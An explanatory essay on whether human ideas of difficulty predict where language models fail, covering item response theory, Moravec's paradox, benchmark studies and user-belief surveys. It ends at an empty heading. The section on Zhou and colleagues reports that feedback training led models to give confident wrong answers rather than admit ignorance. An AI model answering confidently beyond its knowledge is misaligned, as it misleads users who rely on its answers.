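# Predicting where language models succeed and fail from human ideas of difficulty

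## How people judge what another mind will find hard

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, write software, summarise documents and work through mathematics. Many of their answers are right, but the wrong ones usually read just as smoothly, so users have to guess how far to trust a model on a given task.

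Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" to mean accepting a model's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Users usually don't know the right answer when they ask, so they have to judge by other cues. One that comes easily to mind is how hard the task would be for a person. By this reasoning, a user would expect a chatbot that can pass a business school exam to be able to spell.

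"Difficulty" can mean two things here. Human difficulty is how likely people are to fail a task, which testers usually measure as the share of people who get it wrong. A difficulty intuition is a person's judgment of how hard the task is, made without measuring it. The two can differ. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, cite work by Fügener and colleagues in which people's sense of a task's difficulty did not match its actual difficulty.

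### How a language model produces text

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how language models are trained and how they write. During training, a model receives a passage with the last word missing and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "a lower grade than he", "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to make the actual next word more probable. Developers repeat this over a vast collection of web pages, books and transcripts. To write a reply, the finished model computes probabilities for the next word, the software picks one of the likely words and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

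Further training turns this predictor into a chatbot. For example, human workers choose the best of several replies, and developers adjust the model towards those choices. Neither stage has to follow the order of a school curriculum, in which children learn to count before they learn algebra. A model can train on both at once, in whatever proportions the text contains them.

### Why difficulty is a good guide to other people

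A teacher who sees a pupil solve a quadratic equation will assume that the pupil can add fractions. The assumption is usually safe because skills within a subject build on one another, people mostly learn them in a similar order, and someone who has learned the later ones usually retains the earlier ones.

Item response theory, the body of statistics behind most modern standardised tests, turns this into a formula. The simplest version has one parameter for each task:

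P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

P(success) is the probability that a particular person gets a particular task right. θ (theta) is the person's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower. Testers estimate both numbers from who got which questions right, so δ measures a task's difficulty relative to the people who took the test.

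Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the same idea to describe how ordinary observers judge an agent, whether a person or a machine. In their ability model, the observer assumes that the agent has one level of ability in a subject, so success on a hard task implies, or at least makes very likely, success on easier ones. The model requires that a more able agent do at least as well on every task, and that every agent do at least as well on an easier task as on a harder one. Success must also be stronger evidence of high ability when the task is harder, and failure must be stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easier. The one-parameter formula meets all of these conditions, but the model does not depend on it.

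### A worked example

Suppose an observer meets an agent who is either strong or weak, and thinks the two equally likely. A strong agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. A weak agent passes 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. (The formula yields almost exactly these percentages for abilities of 2.6 and 0 and difficulties of −0.4 and 2.2.)

Now the agent fails an easy task, which strong agents do 5% of the time and weak agents 40% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, gives the probability that the agent is strong as the share of all failures that come from strong agents: (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.025 / 0.225, or 11%. If the agent had failed a hard task, the probability would be 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.45), or 31%.

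| What the observer sees | Chance that the agent is strong | Chance that it passes a further hard task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% |
| It passes a hard task | 86% | 53% |
| It passes an easy task | 61% | 41% |
| It fails a hard task | 31% | 25% |
| It fails an easy task | 11% | 16% |

The last column gives the probability that the agent will pass a task it has not tried, which is usually what the observer wants to know. After the agent fails an easy task, for example, this probability combines an 11% chance that the agent is strong (and would pass 60% of the time) with an 89% chance that it is weak (and would pass 10% of the time).

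Observers' judgments of an agent change most when it fails an easy task or passes a hard one. Weak agents fail easy tasks eight times as often as strong agents, but hard tasks only a little over twice as often. Strong agents pass hard tasks six times as often as weak agents, but easy tasks less than twice as often. So people are right to give a lot of weight to a silly mistake or a single brilliant answer, provided the percentages are accurate.

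### When success does not depend on human difficulty

Suppose instead that a strong version of a machine passes 80% of tasks and a weak version passes 40%, whether people find the tasks easy or hard. A failure on any task cuts the chance that the machine is strong from 50% to 25%, and a success on any task raises it from 50% to 67%. The observer can still learn from the machine's record, but knowing how hard people find the tasks in it adds no information.

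An observer who keeps applying the human percentages to the machine underestimates it in some cases and overestimates it in others. After seeing it fail an easy task, they give it a 16% chance of succeeding at a hard one, when the real chance is 50%, so they turn down help that would have been right half the time. After seeing it succeed at a hard task, they give it a 90% chance of succeeding at an easy one, when the real chance is 67%, so they accept wrong answers to simple questions.

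Dreyfuss and Raux call the assumption behind these errors human projection: the observer assumes that whatever predicts human performance also predicts the machine's. They found it when they asked people to forecast ChatGPT's answers to school mathematics questions. Projection and the ability model can fail separately. A machine could have a single level of ability but its own order of difficulty, in which case the formula would still work with the machine's δ for each task in place of the human one. Or it could have no single level of ability, because different systems are good at different kinds of task, and then one result would support few conclusions about other tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux note that researchers have largely not settled whether AI systems fall into one consistent ranking.

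Another reason to doubt that the human percentages carry over is that tests for people contain unstated assumptions. As Mitchell points out in The Yale Review, one such assumption is that nobody taking the test has memorised large portions of the internet. An exam question that most people find hard may be easy for a system if the answer is famous and was in the system's training data.

### Why people start from what they know about people

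Most observers have only the human percentages. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives a general account of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human characteristics to things that are not human, based on one cognitive factor and two motives.

People reason about an unfamiliar agent from the knowledge that comes to mind most easily, which is knowledge of themselves and of other people. Epley and colleagues, quoted in *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), call this knowledge a "readily accessible base for induction about the properties of unknown agents". *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, separates knowledge of oneself from knowledge of people in general. To judge how hard a task will be for a language model, a user might recall their own trouble with long division or the questions most of their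 class got wrong.

One motive for anthropomorphism is the wish for company. The other, which matters more here, is the wish to deal effectively with one's surroundings, which includes predicting what things will do. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 paper on robots, people are more likely to anthropomorphise an agent when its unpredictability makes them anxious and when predicting it is important to them. A humanlike voice or gestures also bring to mind what people know about humans. Chatbots fit this description rather well, since they reply in fluent first-person sentences, their workings are opaque, and users need to know whether to trust them. Altmeyer and colleagues think experts are prone to anthropomorphism too, because AI researchers are under pressure to show that they understand the technology.

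The theory is older than today's language models and covers far more than difficulty. It makes human projection likely but doesn't show that chatbot users do it. Someone who is sure that a chatbot has no mind can still expect it to get wrong the sums that they would get wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux find this fairly understandable, because forecasting what an AI system will get right is complicated, and a reasonable person with little experience of the system falls back on the forecasts they would make about people.

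### The remark that hard problems are easy

Researchers who build machines noticed long ago that what is hard for people can be a poor guide to what is hard for computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His *The Universal Robot* (1991) gives the history behind this remark. By 1965, programs could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, but even the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and sometimes failed. Two decades later, Moravec's university, Carnegie Mellon, had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone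 typed in the moves, but the robots available to move the pieces were complex and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made large parts of the brain very good at both, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. People overlook the older skills because everyone has them. The psychologist Steven Pinker later summarized the observation as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard" in *The Language Instinct* (1994).

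Erdil (2024) suggests in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that this surprises people because we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the typical one, or by how we ourselves compare with the best. Nearly everyone controls their muscles about equally well, so muscle control looks easy, while chess looks hard because experts are far ahead of everyone else. The formula for ability and difficulty has the same limitation. Its δ comes from comparing people with each other, so a task that everybody passes gets a low δ however much computation it takes. The 2021 paper *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* similarly criticises psychologists who treat "difficulty" and "complexity" as the same thing. People find it much harder to multiply two six-digit numbers than to recognise a friend in a photograph, but the multiplication has always been easier for computers.

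The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes this pattern in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, arguing that nobody has tested it. A test would need a sample of all tasks, with a measure of how hard each is for people and for machines. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both and predicting stock prices is hard for both, but researchers find the first kind of task dull and the second hopeless, so they only discuss tasks where people and machines differ. He argues that this selection produces the strong negative correlation between human and machine difficulty. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of what machines could not do until their performance rose sharply around 2012.

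I think the objection succeeds against the slogan but not against the weaker claim that the two kinds of difficulty can differ. Erdil, who accepts more of Moravec's story, says only that they correlate weakly at best, and he too rejects the view that they are unrelated. In any case, Moravec was comparing whole fields, such as chess and walking, whereas a chatbot user wants to know which of two written questions on the same subject the model will get wrong.

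### Where "jagged" comes from

People now call that narrower kind of unevenness "jagged". O'Toole (2026) traced the word's history in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In September 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" in a paper on an experiment with consultants. They wrote that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe how the best models could solve complex mathematics problems and still struggle with very simple ones. His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Mollick replied to point out the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before.

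The two phrases have slightly different meanings. The 2023 paper describes tasks that look equally difficult but turn out differently. Karpathy makes the stronger claim that a system fails tasks people find easy and succeeds at tasks people find hard. From here on, "jagged capability profile" has this stronger meaning. A model could have such a profile and still make most of its errors on questions people find hard.

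Karpathy's example has the same problem that Narayanan found in Moravec's remark. People share a wrong answer about 9.11 because it is absurd, and nobody bothers to post a chatbot's correct subtraction. Systematic tests are better evidence. Mitchell describes one in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as mentioning that five of the kiwis being counted were a bit smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. This weakness is strange by human standards, but to find out whether a model's errors follow human difficulty, a researcher also needs to know how often people get the same questions wrong.

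## Do model errors follow human difficulty? Thirty-two models on five benchmarks

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2024) compares the errors of 32 language models on more than 9,000 questions with estimates of how likely people are to fail each one. The newest model it tests is the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so its results are for systems that are now several generations old.

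Ten of the models belong to OpenAI's GPT series, ten to Meta's LLaMA series and twelve to BigScience's BLOOM series. Some are raw models, trained only to predict the next word. Others were trained further on instructions or human ratings, and Zhou and colleagues call these "shaped-up" models. Nine raw models (six BLOOM and three LLaMA) have a shaped-up counterpart of the same size with the same initial training, so a difference between the two most likely comes from the later training.

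### Five task sets on one scale of difficulty

Zhou and colleagues needed a measure of human difficulty that they could compute for thousands of questions without testing people on each one. They already had human ratings for the science questions. For the other four task sets, they looked for a feature that makes a question harder for people.

| Task set | Questions | What stands in for difficulty | Examples, with difficulty from 0 to 100 |
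| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition of numbers with 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries in the sum | 24427 + 7120: 35 |
| Anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters | "efe" (fee): 18; "ngiotuq" (quoting): 50 |
| City geography | 2,341 | How little known the city is | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto: 92 |
| Science, multiple choice | 1,544 | Human ratings of each question | Light shining through a diamond: 37; a graduate chemistry question: almost 100 |
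| Text transformations | 730 | Length of the text, plus the number of single-character edits between input and output | Find the domain in an email address: 39; list a patient's drugs in alphabetical order: 65 |

To choose these features, the researchers recorded how hard participants on the survey site Prolific expected questions to be and how hard they found them. The researchers kept the features that best matched the expectations. For each task set, they then fitted a curve that converts the feature into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of the time people expect the average person to fail. The sum in the table has one carry and scores 35. Adding 95464 to 47309068053 takes three carries and scores 65.

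The scale records expectations, so if people generally misjudge how hard long anagrams are, the scale contains the same mistake. The participants were mostly non-experts, which makes some scores very high. All three city questions published as examples score above 90, so even the easiest questions in that set may be hard for most people. Zhou and colleagues also warn against reading much into small differences between scores.

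### Fifteen phrasings and three outcomes

The team put every question to every model in 15 phrasings, which they took or adapted from textbooks, exams and the internet. One version of an addition question begins "Make the addition of", another "The sum of". They collected about 4.2 million replies and used simple matching rules to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant replies contain no answer, and include refusals, admissions of ignorance and text unrelated to the question.

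Most tests count only correct replies, so they treat a refusal the same as a wrong answer. But a refusal wastes a little of the user's time, while a plausible wrong answer may end up in a report. Zhou and colleagues therefore also counted "prudent" replies, which are either correct or avoidant.

Phrasing mattered a lot for the raw GPT models and all the LLaMA models, even on addition. The shaped-up GPT models were steadier, though they still answered some questions correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. A few phrasings did better than average on hard questions and worse on easy ones. A user who keeps a wording because it once solved a hard problem could therefore get more wrong answers on easy ones.

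### Accuracy falls with difficulty, but easy questions still go wrong

Zhou and colleagues divided each task set into 30 equal groups, from the easiest questions to the hardest, and computed the share of each outcome in each group. Accuracy fell noticeably as difficulty rose for all the models, and the correlation was high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. So people who expected a 2023 model to do worse on harder questions of the same kind were usually right. However, Dreyfuss and Raux found almost no such relation for ChatGPT on school mathematics.

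The researchers also looked for a range of easy questions that a model answered without error, and found none that would make a model dependable. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest group of questions, after a correction for lucky guesses in the science set. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4's results were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

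These two results are compatible, as a pair of imaginary models shows. Both get half of all questions right.

| Difficulty of the questions | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very easy | 99% | 70% |
| Easy | 95% | 60% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% |
| Hard | 5% | 40% |
| Very hard | 1% | 30% |

Accuracy drops at every step for both models, so both have a perfect rank correlation, which compares only the order of the groups. But a user can trust model A with any easy question and no hard ones. Model B gets three in ten of the simplest questions wrong, and a user who never asked it very hard questions would miss the three in ten that it gets right. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested were more like B.

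The researchers measure this with difficulty concordance, which is how strongly a model's errors concentrate on the tasks people find hard. Concordance is perfect when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. If accuracy falls along a smooth S-shaped curve, the raw value is the steepest slope of that curve. The researchers convert a raw value x to a 0–100 scale with the formula 100 × x / (x + 1), so a slope of 1 becomes 50, a slope of 4 becomes 80, and the score approaches 100 as the drop becomes vertical.

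On this measure, the shaped-up models did worse than the raw ones when the researchers counted correct replies, even though they got more questions right. The most capable shaped-up model in each family did no better than the weaker ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers had been aiming for higher test scores, which a model can reach by solving more hard questions without making fewer mistakes on easy ones. Larger training sets may also contain a higher share of difficult examples.

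### How non-answers became wrong answers

The earliest GPT-3 models often gave responses that nobody could read as answers. This avoidance became less common across the GPT series and had almost disappeared in GPT-4, but newer models gave confident wrong answers to many of the questions that older models had avoided. The LLaMA series changed in the same direction, but less sharply.

A model can become more accurate and still give more wrong answers. Suppose that out of 100 questions a raw model gets 20 right, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong. After further training it gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. Accuracy has more than doubled, and so has the number of wrong answers. Of the questions the model does not get right, the share it answers wrongly instead of avoiding has risen from 20 out of 80 (25%) to 45 out of 50 (90%). Zhou and colleagues track this share and call a high value "ultracrepidarian",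 an old word for people who give opinions on matters they know nothing about.

Training with human feedback tends to raise this share. Raters usually mark down replies that sound uncertain, so the model learns to hedge less even on questions it cannot answer. Some developers explicitly wanted models that were never evasive. Tests that count only correct answers also encourage guessing, because a guess has some chance of earning a point, unlike a refusal.

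Comparing the twin models tests this explanation. The shaped-up twins avoided far fewer questions than the raw ones and gave many more wrong answers. Size also had its own effect, since raw models that took more computation to train gave more correct answers and considerably more incorrect ones.

Most of the avoidance in raw models was accidental, such as answering an addition question with irrelevant text, so the drop in avoidance does not show a loss of caution. When shaped-up models did avoid a question, they more often gave a reason, such as not knowing the answer, which Zhou and colleagues count as progress. But the overall drop in avoidance was much larger than this improvement.

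Models should avoid harder questions more often, but the researchers found only a few weak correlations between difficulty and avoidance, for instance in the last three GPT models on anagrams, cities and science. In the hardest groups, wrong answers rose faster than non-answers in almost every case. Users could not make up for this by checking, because participants in a second study accepted many wrong answers as right.

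### The argument over whether the result was already out of date

Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected comments from several outside researchers when the paper came out. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid pointed out that the journal had received the paper in June 2023 and taken more than a year to publish it. In the meantime OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. He tried the paper's example questions on an early version, o1-preview, and saw a significant improvement on those that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia objected to the choice of tasks. He said that anagrams, long additions and city distances are particularly hard for language models, and he doubted that many people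 use chatbots for them.

Haya Coll's trial was informal, as was the reply, an online addendum in which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. o1-preview correctly unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" as "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" instead of "yummy" for "myyum". The o1 models also spent 50 to 140 seconds or more on some of the hardest questions before giving a wrong answer.

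These examples show that the newer models made such errors, but not how often. The team picked pairs in which a model solved something hard and failed something easy, the kind of selection Narayanan criticised in discussions of Moravec's paradox. To settle the argument, someone would have to test newer models on a fixed set of questions with human results for each.

### Dutch puzzles that people could not solve

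*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) made this comparison for models of 2026, using 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle has three clues that point to one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink like eggnog and a profession all lead to "advocaat", which is the coach's surname and the Dutch word for both the drink and a lawyer. Three native speakers answered each puzzle, and 54% of their answers were correct. The researchers then grouped the puzzles by how many of the three speakers solved them.

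| Accuracy of the model on puzzles solved by | None of 3 people (43 puzzles) | 1 of 3 (47) | 2 of 3 (53) | All 3 (57) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, open model) | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

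Reasoning here means the text that a model generates before its final answer, and many systems let the user choose how much to allow. Accuracy rises with human agreement in every row of the table, partly because puzzles with common words as answers are easier for both people and models. The pattern is less regular for the smallest models.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people had failed to solve, so their failure did not reliably predict the model's. Van Noord and Voors checked these puzzles by hand and found no single cause. They concluded that the model seems better at producing and judging possible answers.

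Human difficulty still predicts where the remaining errors are, and the stronger model's errors are more concentrated on hard puzzles than the weaker model's. GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning failed 27.5% of the puzzles that no person solved and 4.7% of those that everyone solved, a ratio of almost six to one. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 68.6% and 21.1%, or about three to one. The 43 puzzles that no person solved are about a fifth of the set but account for more than half of Sol's errors, compared with a little over a third of GPT-4.1's.

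Meanwhile, the difference in accuracy between the hardest and easiest groups shrank from 48 percentage points for GPT-4.1 to 23 for Sol. Whether human difficulty became a better or worse guide depends on the decision. The model's accuracy on hard puzzles, which is now high, matters to someone deciding whether to ask it at all. For someone with time to check a few answers, the ratio matters more, and it makes sense to check the puzzles they find hard.

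Three judgments per puzzle give only a rough measure of difficulty. If 30% of Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, all three people will still miss it about a third of the time. The 43 puzzles are therefore a mixture of very hard ones and easier ones that all three people happened to miss, which probably makes the model look better than it is. Even in the easiest group, Sol got about one in twenty wrong.

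### When models become too good for the comparison

Human difficulty can predict a model's errors only if the model makes some. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested 31 models and a large group of people on seven kinds of sentence that readers often misunderstand. One example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the question of whether the man hunted the deer. The correct answer is no, because the deer is what ran, but only 13% of people got sentences of this kind right.

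When the researchers ranked the seven kinds of sentence by difficulty, larger models agreed more closely with people. The highest rank correlation was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini. Each tricky sentence also had a plainer version, and both people and models of middling strength did worse on the tricky one. The weakest models did badly on both versions and the strongest did well on both, so neither group showed the gap seen in people.

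Seven sentence types is a small number to rank. The test conditions also made the task harder for people, who saw each sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and had five seconds to answer. The models received the whole sentence at once.

### Reasoning effort and the activations of a model

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied how the link between human and model difficulty changes as one model does more reasoning. They used about 4,000 questions from a mathematics competition for secondary school students. The difficulty scores were estimated from the students' results using item response theory, so they reflect how students performed rather than how hard people expected the questions to be.

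The researchers used activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a question, before it generates any text. They fit linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, with the weights chosen to predict a particular quantity. One set of probes predicted how hard the students had found a question, and another predicted how often the model would succeed on it.

The probes predicted human difficulty well, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.87 across the models tested. They predicted a model's own success less accurately, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.64. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the correlation for its own success fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high.

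The researchers then compared the probe's predicted difficulty for the model with the difficulty for students. The correlation fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. At every setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did. GPT-OSS-20B also generated longer reasoning for questions that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

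Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that human and model difficulty diverge as models become better at problems that are hard for people. The decline from 0.65 to 0.45 supports this less firmly than it seems, because the probe itself became less accurate at higher effort, and noisier predictions correlate less with anything. The model's measured success rates were also coarse, since it had only five attempts per question. The comparison between the probe and the students' results is stronger evidence because it tests both against actual failures. It shows that a model's errors follow some pattern that human difficulty misses, at least for one fairly small model on competition mathematics.

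### Hard mathematics and simple games

The sharpest contrasts in 2026 come from comparing different kinds of task. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest problems, in Tier 4, are at the level of professional research. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which it described as reaching the ceiling.

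ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, says people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the same month, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. Here it sends the state of the game to the model and returns the model's moves.

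The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Changing the harness has a larger effect than changing the reasoning effort. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, against 62.7% for its best run on the Standard harness.

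OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's researchers were puzzled that a model that had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics scored so low on two-dimensional puzzle games. It got 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared this figure with Astra's 99.9%, although the two came from different harnesses.

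Astra's capabilities are jagged on the Standard harness, where it solves almost all of a set of research problems but falls well short on games that people can finish. This jaggedness disappears on the other harness. ARC Prize reports both results but prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies. To predict how Astra will perform in a particular product, a user would need to know how that product handles memory, which can't be inferred from how difficult a task is for people.

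ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and based its benchmark for human speed on the players who completed each level. Every game is solvable, but a typical person may not solve all of them.

### Current models on tasks that people find easy

On some visual tasks the gap is much wider. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has 17 tasks that require looking back and forth across a picture, such as following a rope through its crossings, counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, or finding the shapes that match a template. Three people answered all 85 questions and averaged 96.1%. The best of the six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, even though it topped most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time.

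Coding agents, which can write and run their own image-processing programs, did better, scoring between 24.7% and 50.6%. The agents often failed to notice when a program had misread a picture. Zhang and colleagues did not test Astra. They designed the tasks so that no short description in words would be enough to solve them, which means the results don't measure how often models fail on easy tasks in general. The results do show that leading models of mid-2026 failed on a large class of tasks that people find easy.

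Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, found a milder version of this when they gave 23 models screenshots of eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard participants work. Each model had a limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning and answer together. Every model added three short numbers correctly every time, but average accuracy was 27.2% on counting the zeros in a table of 150 zeros and ones, and 37.0% on copying a string of nine special characters. The researchers describe addition as the more demanding task for people, but this is an intuition from the economics literature, not a result from people who took the same test.

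Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly in 85% of its attempts. When Belotti and colleagues picked the best model for each of the eight tasks, the average was 93.1%, compared with 82.5% for the best single model. To predict errors even on a task as simple as counting, a user needs to know which model will do it.

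## What people infer from one answer: 19,000 judgments across 79 subjects

People deciding whether to give a chatbot a new task seldom have test results to go by, so they usually guess from its answers to a few other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They use the term "human generalization function" for how a person's belief about a model's answer to one question changes after seeing its answer to another. For example, a person who sees a model answer college physics questions may expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

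In their notation, b(x | f) is a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. After the person sees how the model answered another question, x′, the human generalization function gives their updated belief, b(x | x′, f).

### Accuracy on a test and accuracy in use

An ordinary test fixes its questions in advance, so every model gets the same ones. If p(x) is question x's share of the test, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the model's accuracy is the sum of p(x) × t(x) over all questions. In everyday use, people choose the questions, and their choices can depend on the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), question x's share of the questions people ask model f. A model can score badly on this second measure because it makes many mistakes or because people tend to ask it the questions it gets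 wrong.

In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user with 100 questions correctly infers that the first model is good only for arithmetic. After seeing the second model solve a multivariable problem, the user concludes that it can do all of mathematics, as the ability model would suggest.

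| | Arithmetic model | Broader model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on 60 arithmetic questions | 60 | 60 |
| Correct on 20 single-variable calculus questions | 0 | 0 |
| Correct on 20 multivariable calculus questions | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy on all 100 questions | 60% | 80% |
| Questions the user asks | 60 | 100 |
| Accuracy on the questions the user asks | 100% | 80% |

The broader model is at least as good on every question but has lower accuracy in use. This doesn't necessarily make the user worse off, because the broader model also gives 20 more right answers. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, the arithmetic model is worth 60 to the user and the broader one 80 − 20c, so the broader model is worse only if c is greater than 1. Accuracy on chosen questions can also overstate the usefulness of a model that people hardly use, since a model that is asked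 one question and answers it correctly scores 100%.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a weaker model can score higher than a better one on the questions people choose to ask each, even when the better model gets right everything the weaker one does. This requires only that the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. If people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the models' accuracies are 0% and 100%. The proof places no limits on how people choose questions, so it doesn't show that real users would choose this badly.

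Mistaken beliefs are only one possible cause of the gap. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses a theoretical model to show that, of two systems with the same benchmark score, the one with more uneven abilities is less reliable in use. Workers in the model also hand over too many tasks because doing a task without AI takes effort, which they weigh against the task's value to the organisation.

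### A belief before and a belief after

To measure what people infer, Vafa and colleagues ran a survey on Prolific. Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, after passing two checks of whether they understood the task. The survey did not name any model.

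The questions came from two collections for testing language models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks that its designers chose because language models struggled with them, such as tracking objects as people swap them. The researchers kept 22 of its tasks, leaving out six that they thought survey participants would find hard to understand. They also dropped questions longer than 750 characters, which left 16,347 questions on 79 subjects.

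In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, people usually gave the same estimate for one question before and after seeing the model's answer to the other. This is partly because two questions drawn at random from 79 subjects are rarely closely related. Knowing whether a person or a model can answer a question about a television sitcom doesn't help much in predicting how well they do arithmetic. Users' own questions are probably more closely related.

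Unchanged estimates are common even when the questions are related. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people repeatedly judged an AI assistant on the same kind of task and learned each time whether it had been right. They found that the reported belief did not change in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. They warn that people can change their minds slightly without reporting it, because they round their answers or don't bother to move the slider by two points. The same may be true of the survey by Vafa and colleagues, so "no change" there means no reported change.

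### Finding the pairs that matter

Most randomly sampled pairs would have been uninformative, so the researchers collected the data in seven stages. After each stage, they trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. They then drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of the program's predictions and the rest from elsewhere. This is a bandit method, which samples both options that look promising and ones that are less explored. The share of pairs that changed beliefs rose as the survey went on.

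The seven stages produced 18,480 judgments. A final stage added 492 pairs to test the predictions. At least eight people judged each test pair, and the researchers recorded the majority's response, so the total of 18,972 counts each test pair once. Two-thirds of the test pairs came from the top 1% of the program's predictions and one-third from the bottom 1%. The majority's belief changed for 43% of the test pairs, which means it changed for at most about two in three of the pairs that the program had rated most likely to change beliefs.

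### How predictable are people's inferences?

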